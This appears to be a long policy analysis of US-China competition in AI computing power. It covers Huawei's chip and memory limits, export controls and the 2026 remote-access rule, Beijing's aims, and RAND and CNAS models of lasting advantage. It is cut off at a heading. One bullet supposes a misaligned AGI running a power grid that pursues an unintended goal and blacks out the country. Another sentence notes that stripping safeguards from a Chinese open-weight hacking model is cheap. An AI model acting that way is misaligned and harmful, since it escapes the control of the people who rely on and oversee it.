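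SMIC also makes chips slowly. The AI Track reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to produce, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC. An engineer who changes the design to fix a fault might therefore wait most of a year to find out whether the fix worked.

Even so, SMIC could probably make a lot of processors. Rhodium estimates that with very poor yields and a quarter of China's 7-nanometre capacity, China could make enough for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027. With a 50 per cent yield and half the capacity, it could make enough for more than 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its much more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025. SemiAnalysis thinks China could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

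Big Fund III is meant to help China replace the foreign machines in these factories. Since mid-2024, sales in China by the five largest Chinese chip-equipment makers have grown by about 36 per cent a year, according to Rhodium, while sales there by the five largest foreign suppliers have fallen by 3 per cent a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the market. If the whole market followed the same trends, Chinese suppliers would sell as much there as foreign ones in a little over three years. But Naura, the largest Chinese supplier, makes nearly every type of machine except lithography equipment, which SMIC needs most. The factories also need foreign spare parts for their existing machines.

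### The shortage of memory

Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory for its AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung supply about 85 per cent of it worldwide and Micron supplies the rest, but the December 2024 controls stop all three from selling it to China.

Epoch AI considers memory the main near-term limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory and slower substitutes. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. The memory shortage explains how SMIC could make millions of processors while Huawei remained short of finished chips. More money for SMIC would then mostly produce processors that lacked memory.

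Other estimates are similar.

- Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This assumes that Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which the Council considers very generous.
- The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. That would put China at 2 to 5 per cent of the American total.
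- Feith cites a lower estimate from the same institute, in which Huawei produces 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States.

The Council, the Institute for Progress and Feith all support export controls, and a large gap helps their case. Their estimates also depend on guesses about yields and stockpiles that nobody outside the companies can check. But only a very large error would change the conclusion, since Huawei would still be far behind even if it produced three times as much as Epoch expects.

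China may be able to solve the memory problem. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its leading maker of working memory, is only two or three years behind the best companies in ordinary memory chips. Its share of the world's capacity to make them has risen from 10 per cent to more than 16 per cent since 2024. The three foreign suppliers have switched factories to high-bandwidth memory, making ordinary memory scarce and expensive. This has increased CXMT's revenue, which helps pay for its expansion. CXMT hoped to mass-produce HBM3, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, in 2026, but Rhodium considers its ability to do so unproven. Huawei has also developed its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950PR.

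Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease towards 2030, but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. China would then have many more chips than it does now, though each would still be much less powerful than the best American ones.

### Software, foreign chips and idle data centres

Chinese developers also need software that works well on Huawei's chips. Moving a program from Nvidia's CUDA software to another system means rewriting code and finding new bugs. RAND reported in June 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. The government is funding Chinese alternatives to CUDA and encouraging developers to build AI models with Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. This software will improve as more people use it, but companies have little reason to switch while they can still get Nvidia chips.

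Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. But Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the broker Bernstein that Nvidia's share of chip sales in China will fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026, with Huawei taking about half the market. Both claims can be true, because companies keep using chips they bought earlier. They also rent some computing power abroad and buy smuggled chips, and neither appears in sales figures for China.

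A Reuters investigation found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that used restricted Nvidia chips, according to 吳's (2026) *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping even the Hopper chips it was allowed to sell in China. Chinese military organisations repeatedly tried to buy Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in its 2026 report that China still had serious limits in processors, memory, equipment and software, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

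Price is another reason for Chinese companies to prefer American chips. Huawei charges $16,000 for 39 per cent of an H100's computing power, or about $41,000 for the equivalent of one H100. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has better memory, and at an assumed price of $30,000 it would be cheaper. Under the 80 per cent rule, the same budget would therefore buy less computing power at first, but Huawei would have guaranteed customers.

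Some of China's data centres are partly idle even though the country is short of chips. Prior reports that analysts have noticed a mismatch between supply and demand, and that hundreds of projects have reportedly been scrapped. RAND calls the way officials allocate AI chips among companies wasteful. A small data centre in a remote province counts towards the national total of computing power, even though it may have the wrong chips for a customer's software or too few to train a large model.

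The national network is supposed to put such places to use. More than 70 high-speed links now connect major computing hubs with other regions, and a national platform, which Xinhua says has over 10,000 business customers, lets companies buy computing from distant data centres. This should help companies that only need to run finished models, but joining scattered data centres to train a single frontier model is much harder. A November roadmap from three ministries therefore also calls for single clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). With Huawei's newest chips, a cluster of 10,000 would equal about 3,900 H100s, so planners will need to go well beyond that minimum to train frontier models.

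China's spending on chip factories matters most if the United States cuts off China's access to foreign chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. If Washington let them rent from American cloud companies, the American advantage would peak at 7 to 1 in 2027 and fall to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030. If Washington strictly enforced its controls, the advantage would be 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it would rise to 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or fall to 5 to 1 if production grew quickly.

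### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China could supply 280 gigawatts to data centres, more than twice what the United States could. China has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time, so many could run longer. Wind and solar power add to the supply. In Inner Mongolia, renewable electricity costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) a kilowatt-hour, and the cold climate cools data centres for nearly ten months of the year.

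American developers often have to wait for a grid connection, a permit or a gas turbine. If AI needs ever more power, China could plausibly end up building data centres faster. China can also use cheap electricity to make up for inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix, which links hundreds of its older Ascend 910C chips, needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same amount of computing. At that rate, 280 gigawatts in Chinese data centres would do as much work as about 110 gigawatts in those with Nvidia's chips. Rhodium thinks that would still be enough to match total American computing power in 2030.

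But China would need the chips to use this electricity. If each of the 7.4 million Huawei chips in the worked example uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, together they would need about 11 gigawatts, or 4 per cent of what Rhodium thinks China could supply. Running them all year at Inner Mongolia's price would cost about 34 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the plan's average of 400 billion yuan a year. Cheap power makes it affordable to run several weak chips in place of one strong one, but the developer then needs several times as many chips, and China is short of them.

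For the next few years, electricity is more likely to slow the United States down than to speed China up, but the slowdown would have to be very large to close the gap in computing power. If half of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that American companies produce in 2026 sat unused for lack of power, the other half would still provide more than 20 times the computing power of Feith's highest figure for Huawei's output.

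China's grid could become a much bigger advantage in the 2030s if Chinese companies learn to make good chips and memory in large quantities. China could then switch on new chips as fast as it made them, while American companies might still be waiting for power. Rhodium thinks American investment in advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal energy and better transmission could start to produce results at about the same time.

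## 2025 to 2026: what Washington and Beijing have done

China is short of good AI chips, and the United States largely decides how many of the best ones China can buy or rent. Since January 2025 Washington has changed its policy several times. It blocked one Nvidia chip and then allowed it, approved a much better one, and then limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in other countries. Over the same period Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to buy fewer American chips.

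### Orders and plans in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to undo measures taken under Biden's order that hindered that goal, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. The order gave federal agencies no new money or legal powers, and it did not change the rules on chip exports.

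In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not tell which parts of the rule were still valid, because some parts repeated older guidance.

The action plan came out on 23 July. It says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and recommends removing regulations, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. Most of these recommendations needed further action by an agency or Congress. The plan also promotes exports of American chips, models and software. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology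 stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Winning in that sense depends on market share, which a country could gain without building superintelligence, or lose to cheaper Chinese products even if it had the best models.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by another executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers could train scientific models and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. A year earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked for a Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The Genesis Mission instead applies AI to fields such as energy and materials, and its size depends on how much money Congress provides.

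### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just inside the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration wrote to the company, without publishing a new rule, to say that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. This in practice stopped sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July officials promised licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. The payment weakened the official justification for the controls, because a fee does not reduce any threat a chip poses to national security.

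In November 2025 the Review Commission urged Congress to replace the "presumption of denial" for restricted chips with a stricter "policy of denial". Exporters could try to overcome the presumption, but the new policy would bar sales of certain chips if officials judged them potentially harmful, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Three weeks later Trump instead announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

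The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, which is 6.7 times the H20's. The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule in January 2026, which Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. Officials would now consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips on its merits. The exporter had to certify that:

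- there was enough supply for American customers, and making chips for China would not take factory capacity from them
- the buyer had adequate security procedures
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips' performance.

The exporter also had to identify remote users in certain countries. The next day Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of advanced AI chips that were not for the American supply chain. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has to enter the United States for the required testing and is subject to the tariff. The government gets a quarter of the chip's value without taxing exports, which the US constitution forbids.

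The rule allowed but did not require officials to approve sales, which also depended on finding willing buyers in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that, by April, Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the H200 there.

### The accord and the Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke the accord would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, which may matter a good deal to companies that depend on federal contracts and export licences.

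On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). A president can use such a body to coordinate agencies, but can't give it powers over private companies beyond those Congress has granted.

### The rule on rented chips

After the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls in 2023, Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips as developers built data centres there to serve customers in China. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China.

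The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will consider each application on its merits.

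"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s. This fits the figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is also right if it means the B200, which scores about 36,000. A developer training a model at the limit in 16-bit arithmetic, using 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, would get about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

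| Training run | Operations | Time needed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| A model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |

A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to make something like R1 without the data centre needing a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model in any useful time. Renting a little from many places would not help much, because the bureau adds together all the computing power that Chinese customers use at one site, and counts "linked data centres", which share work as a single system, as one site. Separate small sites could still run finished models for users, so the rule restricts training more than everyday use.

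Its main exception covers systems that only recommend products or content. That could be useful to ByteDance, whose TikTok app relies on such a system, but the exception doesn't cover any system that generates new content.

Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whatever the chips are for, because the bureau thinks buyers there are especially likely to divert them. Companies with American headquarters don't need this licence if their suppliers report the sales. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get advanced processors made at foreign factories. It finally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its control on exporting model weights.

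### Whether the rule is lawful

A data centre that already served Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. This may be the hardest part to enforce. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the provider sends no chip, software or technology to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it did not become law.

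The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that it is unclear whether the bureau has the legal authority for everything in the rule. The bureau has a stronger case for regulating chip sales than for telling the owner of chips in Malaysia which customers to serve.

The bureau also claims that some of this was already illegal. A rule of October 2023 required a licence for exports "for an entity" based in China, and the bureau now reads that as covering data centres where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The article in National Law Review treats the claim as close to deceptive, because the 2023 rule did not mention selling computing power and companies had arranged their business accordingly. A court might agree with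 the companies. But a data centre operator that needs next year's Nvidia chips can't easily risk a long fight with the agency that approves them, so the rule may change behaviour even if parts of it are legally weak.

### Dependence or denial

In its announcement, the bureau described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely says that others wrote its rule, and when it does, it usually did not want the rule. In 2025 the Review Commission's top recommendation was to put the government's economic weapons under a single new body, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The government had no such body in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Commerce Department were pursuing different policies.

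They had already disagreed about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group writes that Commerce reportedly paused its investigation after a call from Nvidia's top lawyer, and for months did not restrict Megaspeed, although Bessent and others wanted it to. Then Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy or that he ever gave her confidential information, and China rejects the report. Commerce restricted Megaspeed on 23 November. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal also led to the rule on rented chips.

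This reflects a disagreement about strategy. Huang, Sacks and Nvidia want Chinese companies to keep using American chips. They argue that denying China chips pushes it to build its own industry, while sales pay for American research and let Washington threaten to cut off supply. Bessent's allies, Anthropic and many China hawks want to deny China computing power. They believe the United States has limited time to use its lead, because AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI.

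According to Rhodium Group, the two sides disagree mainly about how suddenly that will happen. If it happens suddenly, delaying China by a few years would be worth almost any lost revenue, but a gradual change would give China time to develop its own chips. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

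On any forecast, Washington can keep China dependent on American chips only if China is willing to buy them, and Beijing was blocking H200s while Washington was offering them. Supporters of dependence could fairly reply that Washington had caused this by being such an unreliable supplier. Even so, threats to cut off supplies work only if Washington sometimes carries them out, and each time it does, China has more reason to buy elsewhere. If Washington denies China the chips instead, American companies and neighbouring countries lose business, and China may retaliate. The larger American advantage in computing power that Rhodium expects from strict enforcement also might not last if Chinese chip production grows quickly.

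Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days. It had ruled out his return, but voted unanimously to bring him back after "input from senior levels" of the US government, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Trump said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back. Within about a week, Trump had approved the strictest chip rule of his second term and helped to restore the rule's best-known critic. Rhodium expects this kind of wavering to continue.

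On 18 November the Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 30 new recommendations. They have no force unless Congress acts on them. One would change the export control law so that anyone selling advanced AI chips to China must first show that the sale would not use up wafers, memory or packaging that American customers need, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). January's rule already asked exporters for similar assurances, but a later administration could drop the rule more easily than a law. The commission also wants independent security tests and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models used in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data.

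### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

China's main AI policy since January 2025 is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. It is meant to spread the use of AI throughout science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications in 2027 and 90 per cent in 2030. Transformer notes that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The name copies Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to put businesses online.

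Officials' careers can depend on meeting these targets from Beijing, and state companies and local governments can spend money on them, though the targets do not bind companies the way an American export rule does. This approach works well for getting AI into factories and local government offices. It is less suited to training one extremely expensive model, and it can be wasteful when every province wants its own projects.

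The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, says that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also means general-purpose AI, so it suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine equal to a human. A government committed to building AGI by 2030 would probably have said more, at least about how to do it.

### Discouraging Nvidia purchases

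Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of the H20 almost as soon as Washington let Nvidia sell it again. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking it or switching it off. Nvidia denied this. The suspicion had some basis, since some American politicians wanted to require tracking technology in exported chips.

H200 sales in China were no better. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs officers were told in January 2026 to block the chip. Beijing also told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their foreign operations, while the American licence conditions required H200s to stay inside China, so a Chinese company couldn't obey both governments. A pseudonymous newsletter is not a strong source for secret customs instructions, but its account is consistent with Lutnick's figure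 of zero sales and with Beijing's earlier instructions to state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

RAND describes this as a trade-off between better models soon and greater resistance to sanctions later. China chose resistance to sanctions, at least for computing inside the country. If its leaders thought that superintelligence was two years away and that the first country to build it would dominate the world, turning down the best chips on offer would be very strange. The choice is probably better evidence of what they expect than any official statement, because it meant giving up better chips. It isn't proof, because they may have thought that the offer would not last or that the chips were bugged, and they let companies go on using American chips abroad.

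### Rare earths

China can also restrict exports that America needs. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production.

On 9 October the Commerce Ministry went much further, adding five more metals to its controls and claiming authority over goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A chipmaking machine built in the Netherlands could now need Beijing's permission because of its magnets. This claim over foreign goods copied the American foreign direct product rule, which regulates a factory in Taiwan because of the American machines in it. The ministry would review applications case by case if the material was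 for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi then met in South Korea on 30 October, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a new rule for a year, which had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. China had used rare earths to get an American export control suspended. When Washington restricted chip rentals a year later, the Chinese foreign ministry said this broke understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". Fear of such measures is one reason Rhodium doubts Washington will fully enforce a policy of denial.

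China's leverage over mineral supplies works best as a threat. If China cut off supplies for years, other countries would pay for new mines and refineries, much as American controls have made Chinese companies pay for Chinese chips. But the mines and refineries would take years to build, and American factories would run short of minerals in the meantime.

### Open-weight models

China's State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) in its joint report with the Select Committee on China. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the strategy as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", or making it inconvenient for foreign users to leave. China's leading developers lose a lot of money, but they can keep prices low partly because state funds and state-owned shareholders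 invest in them and the government subsidises their computing power.

The committees' chairmen compare this to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly right, because a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if China withdraws the model, whereas it would need Huawei for repairs. The chairmen's security argument is stronger. Removing the safeguards from the Chinese open-weight model that is best at hacking costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. The chairmen also cite attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

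Open weights give rivals the same model, so they are an odd choice for a government that wants a monopoly on superintelligence. They make more sense for a country that is behind, because it has less to give away and gains customers and outside help. Beijing's policy might change if Chinese models took the lead. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

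### What Beijing is aiming for

The official documents suggest that Chinese leaders mainly want AI for industry and public services. RAND reached the same view in 2025, but added that they also want it for their armed forces. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, says the Communist Party tends to ask what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years. A secret programme might not appear in public documents, but a frontier programme would need many thousands of good chips in one place. The publication Transformer reports no concerted government move to concentrate computing power in this way. The national computing network seems designed to spread computing power among many customers.

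Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence. They don't all mean the same thing by AGI, and Chinese researchers disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. If they are right, China's factories and robots could matter more than America's data centres.

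Chinese AI companies' low spending can show that China is not keeping up in a race to superintelligence, but not that nobody there wants to win one. Transformer treats it as a sign that the companies are not really racing. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The argument is weak because Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, and Chinese companies can't spend freely on chips that Washington won't let them buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, not money. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the choice of direction to "industry constraints" as well as to Beijing's policy.

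Competition among companies may matter as much as government plans. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that practically every congressional briefing mentions Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it focuses on the brutal competition inside China. Companies competing this hard will keep improving their models whether or not the Politburo believes in superintelligence.

Most likely, the Chinese government wants AI mainly for economic growth and military strength, while some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with its approval and some of its money. This could change quickly, because the state has a lot of influence over these companies and could take over a promising project. A sudden American breakthrough might persuade it to do so.

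### How American companies promoted the race

Washington became sure that Beijing was racing, although it is not clear that it is. A study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026), which a co-author summarises in Transformer, traces how American technology companies have used the idea since 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

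The companies have used the argument for many purposes:

- Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, ran a website saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for it.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the 2025 action plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
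- Scale AI and Palantir called for a bigger military budget for AI, and both won large defence contracts.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

This is good evidence that the people telling the race story have benefited from it, but not that the story is false or that they don't believe it. Aschenbrenner may simply have invested according to his own forecast. The study also finds funding on the other side of the export debate. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, helped fund RAND and another think tank whose staff worked on the Biden administration's chip controls. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

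The race with China has been used to justify opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep chips from China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them there. Biden's officials used it to justify export controls on much of the world, and Trump's used it to justify repealing them. The claim that a policy will help beat China is therefore very weak evidence that it would. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it is an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word China gets almost anything done.

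Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Some evidence for this comes from a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where a Chinese participant complained that the American action plan's opening line about global dominance made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China. One remark isn't enough to show that Chinese policy changed, but the line would plausibly help anyone in Beijing who wanted a larger and less cautious programme.

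### Why some officials fear even a small Chinese lead

Many American officials would worry about what China could do with a lead in AI, even if they had proof that Beijing set out to use it in factories. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that the first country to reach AGI would gain profound military, intelligence and economic advantages. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins suggests even more strongly that the United States could not safely come second.

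The fear is most reasonable for hacking. A model that is a few months ahead could find weaknesses in American power grids or banks before American companies fixed them, and exploiting them would take no new factories or weapons. Officials also can't rule out that AI will soon start improving itself quickly, which might turn a lead of a few months into a large one.

A small Chinese lead in models would face the same obstacles as a small American one, and the United States could use its much larger supply of computing power to catch up. American officials who would find a Chinese lead of a few months intolerable should expect Chinese officials to feel much the same about the existing American lead.

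## 2026: whether a technical lead becomes lasting power

A country with the best AI still has to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence. Jacob Stokes, who worked on Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, examines this step in *Superpowers and AGI*, released on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and argues that the first country to build it would not automatically dominate the other. The AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. An AGI that can do an accountant's job but costs more than an accountant adds little to national power.

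The government would also need the cooperation of whichever company owned the system. Segal notes that Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, a small fraction of what private investors put in.

### Five mechanisms

Stokes names five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China, and illustrates each with hypothetical examples.

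- Economic growth and productive capacity: AGI designs cheaper products and runs factories day and night, so the leader can afford a bigger army without raising taxes.
- Influence over the world's information: most people in a neutral country get their news from a Chinese assistant, and Beijing shapes what they read about Taiwan.
- New military capabilities: a navy uses AGI to find enemy ships sooner and to coordinate thousands of drones.
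- Misalignment or loss of control: an AGI that runs the leader's power grid pursues a goal nobody intended and blacks out the country.
- Political effects: AGI puts millions of people out of work, and angry voters elect a government that abandons the country's allies.

The last two could easily leave the leader weaker than before. Stokes recommends that the United States create programmes to soften AGI's effects on American society and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Such preparation makes sense only if a country that came second could still catch up.

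### RAND's decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, RAND, 23 February 2026) examines the economic route in much more detail. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its early AGI lead widens by itself until, barring a large outside shock, the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes a country's resources, not whether it intends to dominate others.

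The lead can widen through two connected loops. Better AI spreads through more of the economy, and the experience and data from using it help developers improve it further. Wider use also raises the country's income, which pays for more chips and data centres to support still wider use.

Sytsma models this with two economies and measures the gaps between them in logarithms, so a gap of 0 is equality and a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10 per cent. When there are enough chips and any initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

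change in technology gap = −*a* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = −*d* × deployment gap + *ρ* × technology gap

Deployment means how widely the economy uses AI. The rates *a* and *d* are how fast each gap would close without help from the other, as the follower copies the leader's technology and adopts AI itself. *β* is how much wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* is how much better technology widens use. If both gaps tend to close, the lead nevertheless grows when

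*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *d*

If each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year without the other, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lead then grows if *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2, even while the follower keeps copying the leader. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

The lead can also grow because AI speeds up AI research. The technology gap then widens even if deployment contributes nothing, and the model always diverges. Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four scenarios that all begin with the same six-month head start.

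| Scenario | *β* × *ρ* | *a* × *d* | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: AI progress stalls and rivals catch up | 0.005 | 0.06 | The gap closes |
| Stable gap: moderate feedback and scarce chips | 0.08 | 0.02 | A limited gap persists |
| Development flywheel: very strong feedback | 0.81 | 0.04 | The gap becomes enormous |
| Intelligence explosion: the technology gap feeds itself | 0.01 | Does not apply | The gap becomes enormous |

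The stable gap would grow under the formula above, since 0.08 is more than 0.02. Scarce chips prevent this by limiting how widely the leader can use its AI. But scarcity holds the leader back only while it can't buy its way out. When chips are the limit and investment responds quickly, the condition for a growing lead becomes

*β* × *μ* > *a* × (*h* − *μ*)

Here *h* is how fast a gap in hardware would close by itself, and *μ* is how strongly higher income turns into more hardware. In the stable-gap scenario, *β* is 0.2, *a* and *h* are both 0.15, and *μ* is 0.05. The left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap eventually closes. If *μ* rises to 0.07, the left side is 0.014 and the right side is 0.012, so the gap grows. On Sytsma's scale, that change roughly corresponds to raising annual spending on AI infrastructure from 5 to 7 per cent of GDP. The $725 billion that four American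 companies planned to invest in 2026 is a little over 2 per cent of American GDP.

### What the simulations show

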